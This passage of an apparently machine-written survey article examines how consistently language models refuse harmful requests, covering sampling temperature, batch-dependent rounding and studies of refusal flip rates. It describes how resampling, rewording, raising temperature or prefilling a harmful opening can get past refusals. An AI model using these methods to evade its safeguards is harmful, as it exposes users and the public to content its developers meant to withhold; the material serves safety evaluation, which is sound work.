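# Reproducibility of safe language model responses under adversarial prompting, and the limits of guardrail guarantees

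## What would it mean for a safe response to be reproducible?

A large language model is a program that continues text, answering a question piece by piece. Companies that offer these models to the public train them to refuse some requests, such as those for help building a weapon or stalking someone. But a model that refuses a request once may grant it the next time, even if the only difference is the random numbers used to generate the reply. Reproducibility here means how consistently a model responds safely when a user repeats a request, rewords it or insists on it. This matters to people who test models, because one test run is only a sample of a model's behaviour, and to those who deploy them, because a public service answers the same kinds of request repeatedly.

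### How a reply comes about

A language model writes text in tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. At each step the model computes a score, called a logit, for every token in a vocabulary of tens of thousands. A function called softmax turns these scores into probabilities, the software picks one token and appends it, and the model repeats the process with the longer text. The probability of a whole reply is therefore the probability of the first token, times the probability of the second given the first, and so on to the end, as *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (Holtzman, Buys and colleagues, 2019) sets out.

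Temperature enters at the softmax. A token with logit $u_i$ gets, at temperature $t$, the probability

$$p_i = \frac{e^{u_i/t}}{\sum_j e^{u_j/t}}$$

where the sum runs over the vocabulary. Dividing by a small $t$ stretches the gaps between the scores and dividing by a large one shrinks them, so a low temperature sharpens the distribution and a high temperature flattens it.

Suppose a user asks for something harmful and, for simplicity, the reply can open with only two tokens, "Sorry" with a logit of 4 and "Sure" with a logit of 1. If the model, the request and the logits stay the same and only the temperature $t$ changes, the odds of "Sorry" against "Sure" are $e^{3/t}$ to 1. At temperature 1 the odds are about 20 to 1, and "Sure" has a probability of 4.7%. At temperature 0.5 they are about 403 to 1, and the probability of "Sure" falls to 0.25%. At temperature 2 they are about 4.5 to 1, and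 it rises to 18%.

At temperature zero the formula would divide by zero, so software simply picks the most probable token every time. This is called greedy decoding, and in the example the response always opens with "Sorry". In practice, outputs still vary a little. Anthropic's *Method*, a reference page for programmers, states that results at temperature 0.0 "will not be fully deterministic".

The main reason not to decode greedily all the time is that the text suffers. Holtzman and colleagues found that GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, fell into repetitive loops when the software searched for the most probable text. Sampling from the full distribution instead gave incoherent text, which they attributed to the many tokens that are each improbable but together have substantial probability. In *Beyond Tokens*, a survey of decoding methods, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) still give repetitiveness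 as the main drawback of deterministic decoding.

The usual remedy is to exclude the least probable tokens. Top-k truncation keeps the k most probable tokens and rescales their probabilities to add up to 1. Top-p truncation, which Holtzman and colleagues proposed, keeps the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p, so the set is larger when more words are plausible. These settings interact with temperature. With p at 0.95 and temperature at 1, "Sorry" has a probability of 95.3%, so it fills the set by itself and "Sure" can't be sampled. At temperature 2, "Sorry" has a probability of only 82%, so the set also includes "Sure", with a probability of 18%.

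The draws come from a generator that turns a starting number, the seed, into a fixed sequence of random-looking numbers, so the same seed should give the same reply. Cohere, a company that sells access to language models, offers a seed setting but warns that updates to the model may invalidate it. Fixing the seed repeats one draw but does not change the 4.7%.

Customers cannot always change these settings. Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, which Anthropic released in spring 2026, return an error for requests with a non-default temperature, top-p or top-k, according to the release notes in Anthropic's *Claude Platform* (2026). Outside testers of those models therefore have to use the default settings and estimate the distribution of responses by sending the same prompt repeatedly.

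### Why the first words carry so much weight

In the example, a single token determined whether the reply was a refusal. Many models come fairly close to this, because the probabilities for each token depend on all the tokens before it, and text that begins "I cannot" seldom goes on to give instructions.

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, tested models on 330 harmful instructions. Meta's Llama-2-7B-Chat began its reply with "I cannot" or "I apologize" in 96.1% of cases, and Google's Gemma-7b-1.1-IT began with "I am unable" in 96.7%. The researchers then took the base versions of both models, which have had no safety training, and started each reply with "I apologize, but I cannot". This opening alone had most of the effect of safety training, reducing the share of harmful replies from 68.6% to 2.1% for Llama and from 85.4%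 to 1.0% for Gemma.

Qi and colleagues also compared the next-token probabilities of the trained and untrained versions along harmful replies, and found the difference concentrated in the first few tokens. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) argues that this happens because the rest of a refusal is already likely once it has begun, which leaves training little to correct in the later words. Little therefore restrains a reply that gets past its opening without refusing. When Qi and colleagues began replies with increasingly long stretches of harmful text, the rate of harmful continuations rose from near zero to more than 50%.

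Many newer models reason in writing before they answer, but the decision to refuse still seems to come early. Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026) studied four openly available models, the largest of them GPT-OSS-20B, in *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* They trained a simple classifier on each model's internal state at the first token of the reasoning to predict whether the final answer would be a refusal. It scored between 0.84 and 0.95, where 0.5 is chance and 1 means every refusal ranks above every compliance. The token itself predicted almost nothing, so a reader could not spot the decision from that word. When they cut the reasoning off after its first fifth and sampled several answers from that point, the answers mostly agreed. The prediction is good but not perfect, and the classifier mostly had to tell different prompts apart, so the same prompt could still produce a refusal in one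 sample and compliance in another.

The chance that one sampled reply to a given prompt is unsafe is that prompt's failure probability. With two possible openings it splits into two terms:

$$p = P(\text{Sure})\,P(\text{unsafe}\mid\text{Sure}) + P(\text{Sorry})\,P(\text{unsafe}\mid\text{Sorry})$$

Suppose, for illustration, that 90% of replies opening with "Sure" and 1% of those opening with "Sorry" are unsafe. The probability of an unsafe reply is then 17% at temperature 2, 5.2% at temperature 1 and 1.2% at temperature 0.5. Most of that 1.2% comes from replies that open with "Sorry", so making "Sorry" an even more likely opening would not remove that risk. This calculation applies temperature only to the choice of opening, but a real change in temperature would also affect the later tokens.

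### Guardrails, jailbreaks and judges

Developers usually train a model for safety by having it imitate examples of good replies, including refusals, and by adjusting it towards the replies that people prefer. They can also add an input filter, which checks the request before it reaches the model, and an output filter, which checks the reply before it reaches the user. Claude Opus 5.5, for instance, runs with separate classifiers for cybersecurity and biology. According to Anthropic's *What's new in Claude Opus 5.5*, a declined request comes back marked as a refusal, along with the policy area concerned.

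Here, a guardrail means any mechanism of this sort, including training, that is meant to keep unsafe output from the user. *SoK* (Wang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), a survey of such defences, uses the word only for the external filters. But its definition of a successful attack covers both layers, because the filter must let the exchange through and the model must have written something harmful.

A jailbreak is a prompt written to make a model produce what its developers trained it to refuse. To check whether a jailbreak worked, researchers use a judge, a person or (more often) another model that labels the reply safe or unsafe. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, describe the test as a chain in which an attacker produces a prompt, the target model replies, and the judge returns 1 or 0.

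The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of harmful requests for which the attack obtains a reply judged unsafe. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) point out that the name is misleading because the rate counts requests, not individual attacks. The rate therefore depends on how many attempts are allowed per request, and ASR@N denotes the rate when N are allowed. It also depends on the judge. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2026) had two models classify 35,005 replies as refusing, partly complying or complying, and they agreed on 89.1%.

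### Five things "reproducible" can mean

Calling a model's safe behaviour reproducible might mean that the model produces identical text on every run, makes the same decision on the same prompt, has the same overall failure rate, keeps its decision when the prompt is paraphrased, or keeps its decision under pressure. People easily confuse these meanings, and any of them can hold while another fails.

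Larsen's experiment shows that a model can repeat a decision without repeating its text. Larsen ran 876 harmful prompts through several small open models, five times each at temperature zero. Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 7B gave five identical replies for only 17.6% of the prompts, but its decision flipped (changed between refusing, partly complying and complying) on just 9.2%. For Llama 3.1 8B the figures were 73.4% and 5.1%. Most of the variation was therefore in wording, not in the decision. The judge that labeled the replies was also inconsistent, giving mixed labels to 9 of the 154 prompts on which Qwen's five replies matched exactly.

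A steady failure rate does not mean that a model will make the same decision each time it receives the same request. Suppose two models are tested on ten harmful requests. Model A always complies with one particular request and always refuses the other nine, while Model B has a 10% chance of complying with each request each time. Both have a steady failure rate of 10%, but only A's decisions are repeatable. The difference matters if a user is willing to ask again, because A will keep refusing the same nine requests, while B will eventually comply with all ten.

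Something like this happens in real models. Chouldechova and colleagues ran 100 harmful prompts through two Llama 2 chat models under 49 combinations of decoding settings, drawing 49 replies per prompt under each combination. The average success rate of a single attempt stayed near 0.2 except at the highest temperatures, but this average hid changes in individual prompts. As the temperature rose, many prompts became less likely to succeed, while others whose chance of success had been practically zero gained a small one. The models were shifting from the pattern of A towards the pattern of B.

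Testing whether a response is reproducible under paraphrase or pressure takes more than one prompt. A model might refuse on every draw to give a private person's home address, but answer on every draw when the user asks where that person lives. Its decision is repeatable for each prompt but changes with the wording. Another model might refuse both wordings, then supply the address when the user asks for the third time. Giving way like this on a position the model should keep is called folding. A model could also refuse at random half the time at first, but then stick to any refusal for the rest of the conversation, however hard the user pushes. And if testers reword a whole set of requests, the failure rate may stay the same even though different requests fail.

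All of these are kinds of consistency, and a model can be consistently unsafe. If the two logits in the worked example were swapped, so that "Sure" had 4 and "Sorry" had 1, greedy decoding would open with "Sure" every time. With the original logits, a tester who uses greedy decoding sees "Sorry" in every run and records no failures, even though about one reply in 21 opens with "Sure" at temperature 1. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) argues that deterministic safety tests in general underestimate risk because they hide rare harmful outputs.

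### What a guarantee has to state

A failure rate from a test describes the cases tried, while a guarantee makes a claim about cases nobody has tried yet. To be meaningful, a guarantee has to specify the event it rules out or bounds, the inputs it covers, and the assumptions it rests on. Chouldechova and colleagues similarly ask anyone who reports an attack success rate (ASR) to specify a criterion of success, a distribution of harmful requests, and the conditions under which the attacker works.

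A modest claim of reproducibility, for example, would be that the chance of the judge labeling a reply unsafe is at most 1% for requests from the same source as last month's traffic, provided that the model, its decoding settings and its filters stay the same.

The event in that sentence is a label assigned by a judge. Chouldechova and colleagues distinguish the true criterion of harm from the judge that stands in for it, and a bound on the judge's labels applies to harm only to the extent that the judge is accurate. A rule can be exact and still have nothing to do with safety, as in their example of a rule that counts a reply as undesirable if it contains the word "hibiscus". They also note that researchers increasingly question equating refusal with safety. The event can also be repeatability itself, so a company could guarantee byte-identical replies without making its users any safer.

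As for the inputs, the example covers an average over a stream of requests. Write $p(x)$ for the failure probability of prompt $x$, and $D$ for the distribution that the requests come from. The example promises

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D}\,[p(x)] \le 0.01$$

which is compatible with a prompt that fails every single time, so long as it makes up no more than 1% of the traffic. An attacker will go looking for exactly that prompt. Wang, Ji and colleagues accordingly define the attacker's goal as the largest failure probability over all possible prompts, and to hold against such a person the guarantee would have to read

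$$\sup_{x}\, p(x) \le 0.01$$

which is a far stronger claim. Between the two lie guarantees for a finite list of prompts, or for every prompt within some stated distance of a known one.

A guarantee can most easily lapse unnoticed when its assumptions stop holding. "From the same source" is an informal version of exchangeability, the assumption that the order of test cases and future cases carries no information. It fails once users learn which wordings work and start to favour them. The fixed settings matter just as much. In the worked example, "Sure" was more than 70 times as likely at temperature 2 as at temperature 0.5, so a bound established at the lower temperature would provide little assurance at the higher one.

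A certificate is a proved bound on a system's failure probability for a stated set or distribution of inputs. A system can easily get the strongest certificate by returning the same apology to every prompt, since its failure probability is then zero on all prompts, with no assumptions about who is asking. Such a system is useless, so a certificate is of interest only if the system still answers ordinary questions.

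## Why can the same prompt get different answers at temperature zero?

The same prompt often gets different replies on real servers, even though greedy decoding involves no random draw. Computers round when they add, so the order in which a server adds numbers can change the result, and that order depends on how busy the server is.

### From an addition to a different reply

Computers usually store fractions and very large numbers in floating-point form, as a limited number of significant digits plus an exponent that sets the scale. Every addition rounds its result to fit, so the order of the additions can change the total. An extreme case appears in Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, an article that the AI company published in September 2025:

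$$(0.1 + 10^{20}) - 10^{20} = 0, \qquad 0.1 + (10^{20} - 10^{20}) = 0.1$$

On the left, rounding removes the 0.1 because it is so small next to $10^{20}$. On the right, the two huge numbers cancel before the 0.1 is added.

A model's logits are computed from many long sums. Graphics processors (GPUs) compute these sums with small programs called kernels, which divide the work among many cores. A server processes users' requests in batches, whose size varies with demand. Each core can compute whole sums when the batch is large, but a small batch would leave some cores idle, so many kernels split each sum into pieces, compute the pieces on different cores and add up the partial totals.

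Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits and has to add 1000, 4, 4 and 4. The correct answer is 1012. One core working from left to right gets 1004, which rounds to 1000, and it loses the other two 4s in the same way, so its total is 1000. Two cores that add two numbers each get 1000 and 8, and their total of 1008 rounds to 1010. Each method gives the same result every time, but which one a request gets depends on how many other people are using the server at that moment.

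A kernel is batch-invariant if its result for one request doesn't depend on which other requests the server processes with it. Most kernels are not batch-invariant, and Thinking Machines Lab considers this the main reason nearly all hosted models give varying replies at temperature zero. The company disputes the more common explanation, that cores working in parallel finish in an unpredictable order. It multiplied the same two matrices 1,000 times on a GPU and got bit-for-bit identical results every time. It also points out that a model normally computes the next token without any step in which the order of addition depends on which core finishes first.

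These rounding differences are tiny and change a greedy reply only when two tokens nearly tie. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025, presented at the NeurIPS conference) gives an example from two runs of the same question. In one run, the model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%. In the other, "have" led by 46.65% to 46.64%.

A rounding error can shift a probability by three percentage points because the number format in use, BF16, is coarse. Between 16 and 32, it can only represent numbers in steps of 0.125, and a gap of 0.125 between two logits gives the odds of 49.75 to 43.91. If the logits lay in that range, a single rounding step erased the lead of "know". Once greedy decoding has picked a different word, the two replies diverge.

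### How much replies vary

Thinking Machines Lab gave Qwen3-235B, a large open model from Alibaba, the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero. It got 80 distinct replies, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 replies were identical for the first 102 tokens, then 992 said Feynman was born in "Queens, New York" and eight said "New York City". The replies diverged further after that.

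Yuan and colleagues also varied the hardware. They ran four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on mathematics and programming problems, using greedy decoding on 12 set-ups that combined two types of GPU, two or four GPUs, and three batch sizes. The largest effect was on DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a model that reasons in writing before it answers. Across the set-ups, its accuracy on the 30 competition problems of AIME 2024 had a standard deviation of 9.15 percentage points, and its reply length had a standard deviation of about 9,200 tokens. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which does not reason first, the figures were 1.71 points and 211 tokens. A long chain of reasoning has many more places where two tokens can be nearly tied, and the researchers also found that the top two tokens often had very similar probabilities in the reasoning models.

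AIME has only 30 problems, so one changed answer moves the score by more than three points, which exaggerates the instability. On the 500 problems of MATH500, more than 90% of the DeepSeek model's replies diverged at some point between set-ups, but the standard deviation of its accuracy was only about one point. Most of the divergence evidently did not change the score, although gains and losses on individual problems can also cancel out.

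### Two ways to get the same reply

One remedy is to write kernels that add in the same order at every batch size. When Thinking Machines Lab used such batch-invariant kernels, all 1,000 Feynman replies were identical. These kernels are slower because they can't always use the fastest method for each batch. On one GPU with a smaller Qwen model, 1,000 short replies took 26 seconds with the standard version of vLLM, a widely used serving program, and 55 seconds with the deterministic one. An improved kernel for one part of the computation reduced this to 42 seconds, and the company had not yet put much effort into optimizing the deterministic version.

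The other remedy is to round less. BF16 stores 7 bits of a number's fraction, while the 32-bit format FP32 stores 23. In FP32 only 2.2% of the MATH500 replies diverged, but memory use and running time doubled. Yuan and colleagues therefore propose LayerCast, which stores the model's weights in 16 bits and converts them to 32 bits just before each calculation. It uses 34% less memory than full FP32 and keeps divergence below 3.4%.

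Higher precision makes near-ties less likely to flip on any hardware, but some still do. Batch-invariant kernels remove the effect of other users' requests, but only while the hardware and software stay the same, so a different type of GPU may still give a different reply.

### Do refusals change too?

A changed answer about Feynman's birthplace is harmless, but the same mechanism could turn a refusal into an answer. Kadadekar (2026) tested this in *A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving*, an ICML workshop paper, using greedy decoding throughout. Three small models, of 1 to 3 billion parameters, received harmful requests, jailbreaks and bias-sensitive prompts in batches of different sizes, with ordinary knowledge and reasoning questions as a control. The label that an automatic scorer gave a reply changed with the batch in 0.51% of the safety cases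 and 0.14% of the control cases. This looked like evidence that batching affects refusals in particular.

Most of the apparent changes were scoring errors. Kadadekar reviewed 63 candidates by hand and judged 17 to be real. In the other 46, the scorer had made a mistake, such as counting a reworded refusal as a change. Kadadekar puts the corrected rate at roughly 0.16%, although 17 out of all 31,410 scored cases would be about 0.05%. The estimate is rough because one person did all the reviewing. Larsen found far higher flip rates at temperature zero, but that study ran each prompt five times and counted partial compliance as a separate category, both of which make it more likely that a flip will be recorded.

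The apparent weakness of refusals also disappeared when Kadadekar extended the test to 15 models. Safety labels changed about as often as control labels, at rates between 0% and 2.39% depending on the model. A model's rate had no detectable connection with the kind of safety training it had received, but it correlated strongly (0.91) with how often the model's text changed at all between batches. Responses changed from compliance to refusal 159 times and from refusal to compliance 81 times. These labels also came from an automatic scorer, so the true rates are probably lower.

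In a separate experiment, Kadadekar varied which other requests shared the batch and found no overall effect, although the experiment could only have detected a change of about 4.7 percentage points or more. Of the 31 replies whose safety changed, 28 became less safe, an imbalance worth watching. But Kadadekar could confirm that the requests had shared a batch in only 22.1% of cases.

To find the cause, Kadadekar took 55 cases whose labels had changed earlier and reran them on the same type of GPU with standard and batch-invariant kernels. The standard kernels changed 22 labels again, while the batch-invariant kernels changed none and produced replies that matched word for word. Because Kadadekar chose cases that had already flipped, 22 out of 55 is not a failure rate. The comparison does show that the kernels caused the flips, at least for three small models on one set-up.

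Such flips should be rare, because a rounding step of 0.125 can only reverse a lead of about that size. In the earlier example, the logits for "Sorry" and "Sure" were 3 apart. If "Sorry" led by only 0.125, the model would open with "Sure" in about 47% of samples at temperature 1, so anyone who sampled a few replies would discover the problem even without rounding differences. A harmless near-tie early in a long chain of reasoning might still lead to a different decision further on, but Kadadekar's small models provide little evidence about that case.

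Kadadekar recommends testing refusals with the batch size and kernels that the deployed system will use, but checking the effect of quantization first. Quantization stores a model's weights with fewer bits to save memory, and in companion studies on the same equipment it had much larger effects than batching.

### What customers of hosted models can still set

Anyone who runs an open model can choose the kernels and decoding settings, but customers of hosted models have less and less control over them. In November 2025, Google's *New Gemini API updates for Gemini 3* only advised developers to leave the temperature at its default of 1.0. With a later model, according to Google's *Gemini 3.6 Flash*, the service ignores any custom temperature, top-p or top-k. The service also ignores these settings for the next version, and Google's *Developer's guide to Gemini 3.7 Flash* tells developers to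 control determinism through the amount of reasoning and a fixed answer format, neither of which makes the choice of tokens greedy.

In its *Claude Platform release notes* (2026), Anthropic warns developers moving from the previous Haiku that Claude Haiku 5.5, released in October 2026, can return an error if a request includes these settings, much like Opus 4.7 and 4.8. The older Claude Sonnet 4.6 apparently still accepts them, since according to a note of November 3 its text may lack Anthropic's watermark when a request changes the temperature. OpenAI's GPT-5 models of 2025 were already restrictive. A developer in the forum thread *GPT-5 models* quotes an error message that allows only the default temperature of 1.

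Gemini 3.6 Flash ignores the temperature setting, which is worse for a tester than returning an error. A script that sets the temperature to zero will still run, and its author may report the results as greedy when they were produced with Google's own setting.

Setting a seed helps only partly. According to Google's *Content generation parameters*, the model makes "a best effort" to repeat its response when the seed is fixed, but Google doesn't guarantee deterministic output.

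The restrictions also affect guardrails that use a hosted model as a checker. NeMo Guardrails, an open-source toolkit from Nvidia, can use a model to judge whether an input or output is acceptable, and it set the temperature to 0.001 to keep the judgment consistent. *fix(llm): filter temperature parameter for OpenAI reasoning models* (Pouyanpi, 2025) reported that OpenAI's reasoning models rejected requests with this setting. The fix omits the temperature for those models, so the check runs at temperature 1 and its result is also randomly sampled.

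Testers who can only sample can still avoid most of the rounding problem if they take enough samples. Yuan and colleagues also ran the DeepSeek model at temperature 0.7 in BF16. When they averaged its AIME accuracy over 16 samples per problem, the standard deviation across six set-ups was 1.7 points. With 64 samples per problem, it fell to 0.4 points.

### Is deterministic serving worth having?

Thinking Machines Lab regards nondeterminism as a fault that engineers can understand and remove. For safety work, the best argument for removing it is that developers could then replay failures exactly. Suppose a user reports a harmful reply that the model gives once in a thousand attempts. On an ordinary server, the company would need a thousand reruns, on average, to see it again. On a deterministic server, it could feed in the logged prompt and seed, get the same reply and work out which guardrail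 had missed it. An auditor could check a company's account of an incident in the same way. Developers could also compare replies before and after an update and know that any difference came from the update. This requires an exact record of the prompt and settings, and the same hardware and software.

Some users want determinism as a safeguard in itself. In the forum thread *Temperature in GPT-5 models*, a developer who works in healthcare calls locking down the variability of responses "a valuable control for clinical risk". If responses were deterministic, someone could check the reply to a prompt, and anyone who typed exactly the same prompt would get that reply.

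*Stochastic CHAOS*, written partly in answer to Thinking Machines Lab, criticizes greedy safety tests and, by extension, determinism as a default for serving. The paper sorts prompts by running each one greedily and then sampling it several times. If the greedy reply is safe but at least one sample is harmful, the prompt has "concealed risk", which a greedy test misses.

The paper also claims that a larger share of the risk is hidden in more capable models, but the figures in its model comparison come from what it calls "our simulations", so they aren't evidence about the models it names. Greedy tests can also overstate risk, because a prompt with a 55% chance of an unsafe opening counts as a certain failure.

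The objection applies to greedy decoding, which deterministic serving doesn't require. With batch-invariant kernels and a recorded seed, a tester could draw 100 random replies to a prompt, count the harmful ones and replay any of them later. *Stochastic CHAOS* itself accepts exact determinism for regression tests, forensic analysis and scientific audits. The remaining disagreement is over whether ordinary users should get deterministic replies by default. Deterministic serving is also slower, which is another reason not to make it the default.

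Determinism is a weak defence. It stops an attacker from getting a new reply by resending the same prompt, but the attacker can change a word instead. That edit usually changes the logits far more than rounding does, and may produce a completely different reply. *Stochastic CHAOS* points out that a deterministic server also makes successful jailbreaks more dependable. People who copy a prompt that works one time in 20 on a sampling server will usually have to send it several times, whereas a prompt that works on a deterministic server will work for everyone who copies it, until the company changes the model or blocks the prompt.

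## How often does a refusal change when a prompt is resampled or reworded?

Numerical rounding seldom changes a refusal, but resampling or rewording the prompt does so more often. When a researcher ran harmful prompts 20 times each through four small open models, the model switched between refusing and complying at least once for 18 to 28% of the prompts, depending on the model. In a test of five larger models, 5 to 13% of harmful prompts got a safe reply in their original wording but an unsafe reply when reworded. A model may also answer a harmless question and then refuse a paraphrase of it.

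### Running the same prompt 20 times

Larsen's 20-run experiment used 876 harmful requests from two standard collections, AdvBench and HarmBench, with no jailbreak added. Four models of 7 to 12 billion parameters each answered every request five times at each of four temperatures (0, 0.3, 0.7 and 1.0), producing 70,080 replies. A judge model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, labeled each reply as refusing, partly complying or complying.

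Larsen summarizes the replies to each prompt in a Safety Stability Index. If $n_c$ of the $N$ replies to prompt $x$ have the label $c$, then

$$\mathrm{SSI}(x) = \frac{\max_c n_c}{N}$$

so a prompt with 14 refusals, 4 partial answers and 2 full answers has an index of 14/20, or 0.7. An index of 1 means that the decision never changed, and Larsen calls a prompt unstable if its index is below 0.8. The flip rate is more sensitive. One exception in 20 replies counts as a flip but leaves the index at 0.95.

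| Model | Flips, all 20 runs | Flips, five runs at temperature 0 | Flips, five runs at temperature 1 | Unstable prompts | Replies that refuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 18.4% | 4.9% | 12.6% | 6.7% | 78.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 27.3% | 5.1% | 23.6% | 10.4% | 79.3% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 26.3% | 9.2% | 22.8% | 12.0% | 81.3% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 27.7% | 12.0% | 18.4% | 11.8% | 92.5% |

Gemma refused least often but had the most repeatable decisions, while Qwen 3 refused most often but had the highest overall flip rate. So a high refusal rate doesn't guarantee that a model will refuse the same request again. Some of the flips, particularly at temperature zero, are errors by the judge.

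The flip rate also depends on how many times the tester runs each prompt. If a model departs from its usual decision 5% of the time, the chance of seeing at least one departure is 23% in five runs and 64% in 20. Readers therefore can't directly compare flip rates from studies that used different numbers of runs.

Stability depends heavily on the kind of request. Larsen sorted the prompts by keyword and found 112 that concerned copyright, such as requests for a passage from a protected work. Their average index was 0.568, 89% of them were unstable, and the model complied fully in 46% of runs. The 15 self-harm prompts had an average index of 0.990, and none was unstable. Hacking requests were in between, at 0.862. Larsen suggests that safety training gives clear guidance on self-harm but leaves unclear whether reproducing copyrighted text is harmful. The roughly 100 unstable copyright prompts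 account for a large part of the instability in the whole set, so the 18 to 28% figure probably overstates the problem for weapons or violence.

Giving partial answers their own label also inflates the flip rate. Averaged over the four models, 24.9% of prompts flipped. If partial answers count as refusals, only 11.4% did, so more than half of the prompts that flipped did so only between refusal and partial compliance. If partial answers count as compliance, the rate is 17.8%. The right rate depends on whether a hedged, incomplete answer would help someone do harm, which the labels don't measure.

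Larsen also checked how often a single run would mislead a tester. For Llama 3.1 8B, one run agreed with the majority of five runs on 98.7% of prompts at temperature 0 and 90.3% at temperature 1. Matching the majority is a lenient standard for safety. If a prompt gets four refusals and one harmful answer, the majority label is a refusal, so a test that sees only one of the refusals counts as correct.

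### A hundred runs per prompt

Five runs per setting are too few to measure a failure probability of 1 or 2%. Broadwater (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing*, took up to 100 samples per prompt. The method, APST, borrows from engineering, where manufacturers expose components to heat or vibration to bring out rare faults sooner. APST stresses a model by repeating the prompt and raising the sampling temperature. Broadwater treats each reply as an independent trial and estimates a prompt's failure probability as the share of its replies that fail.

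The main experiment used about 90 prompts, five from each of 18 risk categories in the AIR-BENCH 2024 safety test. GPT-4o, GPT-OSS 20B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3N E4B answered each prompt 100 times at temperature 0, 50 times at 0.5 and 20 times at 0.8, and GPT-4o-mini judged the replies. All four models failed some of the time, even at temperature zero. How often they failed depended heavily on what counted as a failure, as Broadwater showed by comparing two of them at that temperature:

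| What counts as a failure | Gemma 3N E4B | GPT-OSS 20B | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful content | 5.4% | 1.3% | 4.25 |
| Harmful content, or no explicit refusal | 19.5% | 1.7% | 11.37 |
| Harmful content, no explicit refusal, or incoherent text | 19.5% | 7.8% | 2.49 |

Gemma does worse than GPT-OSS on every definition, but the gap ranges from 2.5 times to more than 11 times. In 14% of its replies, Gemma neither gave harmful content nor clearly refused. The judge's instructions put replies in this group if they sidestepped a harmful request without saying no. GPT-OSS almost always refused explicitly, but 6% of its replies were incoherent. The narrowest definition best suits a company worried about harm, because incoherent text is a product fault but doesn't help anyone build a weapon.

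Broadwater argues that ordinary tests hide these differences. With three replies per prompt at temperature zero, Gemma scored 0.978 out of 1 and GPT-OSS 0.989. Under Broadwater's scoring rule, which gives half a point for a missing refusal, the label rates from the 100-reply test work out to about 0.88 for Gemma and 0.92 for GPT-OSS. The number of replies can't explain the gap, since the average over three replies has the same expected value as the average over 100. The two tests must have differed in some other way, most likely in how the judge scored the replies.

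More samples help identify prompts that fail only occasionally. For each of the four models, the share of prompts with no failures was lower in the longer test.

### Does a higher temperature cause more failures?

A higher temperature makes individual decisions less repeatable. Averaged over Larsen's four models, the flip rate across five runs rose from 7.8% at temperature 0 to 19.4% at temperature 1. The effect on overall safety is less clear, because failures rise with temperature in some experiments, stay flat in others and fall in one.

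Broadwater found no consistent effect of temperature on failure rates. In a preliminary experiment with Gemma 3N, failures rose from about 5.5% at temperature 0 to 7.6% at temperature 1. The main experiment used different prompts and temperatures only up to 0.8. As temperature increased, the failure rates of Gemma, GPT-4o and Qwen 2.5 barely changed, while that of GPT-OSS fell from about 8% to 3%.

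At temperature zero, harmful content and missing refusals together made up only 1.7% of GPT-OSS's replies, so at least three points of the five-point fall must have come from less incoherent text rather than less harm. A little randomness may have broken the repetitive loops that Holtzman and colleagues described.

A wider range of temperatures gives a different picture. *Evaluation and Restoration* and its test of OLMo-3-7B, a small open model, illustrate this.

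*Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) reports that the share of unsafe replies to one set of harmful prompts stayed between 3.0% and 4.1% up to temperature 1.0. That range is hardly wider than the gap between two greedy runs of the same model, which gave 3.0% and 3.9%. At temperature 1.3, the share rose to 8.3%. On another set of prompts, it stayed below 6.5% up to temperature 1.0 and reached 14.1% at 1.3. By 1.6, the text was breaking down.

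Top-p truncation may explain why the rise was so sudden. The OLMo test used a top-p of 0.9, which limits sampling to the most likely tokens that together reach 90% of the probability. In the example where "Sorry" has a logit of 4 and "Sure" has 1, "Sorry" alone reaches 90% until the temperature passes about 1.37, so "Sure" can't be sampled below that point. Just above it, "Sure" has about a 10% chance. With truncation off, Larsen found that flips were already more common at temperature 0.3 than at 0.

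With jailbreak prompts, attacks seem to start succeeding more often at lower temperatures. *Towards Safer Large Reasoning Models by Promoting Safety Decision-Making before Chain-of-Thought Generation* (2026) tested two small reasoning models after extra safety training. The attack success rate (ASR) tended to rise with temperature, and on one set of jailbreak prompts it rose steeply at temperatures above 0.8. Top-p and top-k had milder effects. A jailbreak presumably makes refusal less likely relative to compliance, so less randomness is enough to change the response.

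Average compliance can also stay flat while individual decisions become less repeatable, as Chouldechova and colleagues found in Llama 2. If "Sorry" leads "Sure" by one logit on one prompt and trails it by one on another, raising the temperature from 0 to 1 raises compliance from 0% to 27% on the first prompt and lowers it from 100% to 73% on the second, so the average stays at 50%. In Larsen's data, full compliance was least common at temperature 1 (3.0%), but Larsen warns that this may be because the replies were less coherent.

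Howard, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Refusal-Gated Decoding*, measured only changes from refusal to non-refusal. They tested seven models with up to 27 billion parameters, including recent ones such as Qwen3.8-27B. For each model, they took prompts it refused under greedy decoding and sampled ten replies to each, using truncation to keep the text coherent. At temperature 2.0, between 84% and 98% of the sampled replies were still coherent refusals, depending on the model. But 14.5% to 38% of the prompts received at least one coherent non-refusal.

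These figures exclude prompts that the model answered under greedy decoding but refused when sampled. About half of the 2,650 test prompts were also ones that a model should answer, so some of the lost refusals were mistaken. Temperature 2.0 is also well above normal settings. Together, the experiments suggest that up to about temperature 1, randomness mostly makes it harder to predict which harmful requests will succeed. At higher temperatures, or under a jailbreak, it can also increase the number that succeed.

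### How the first sentence can settle the outcome

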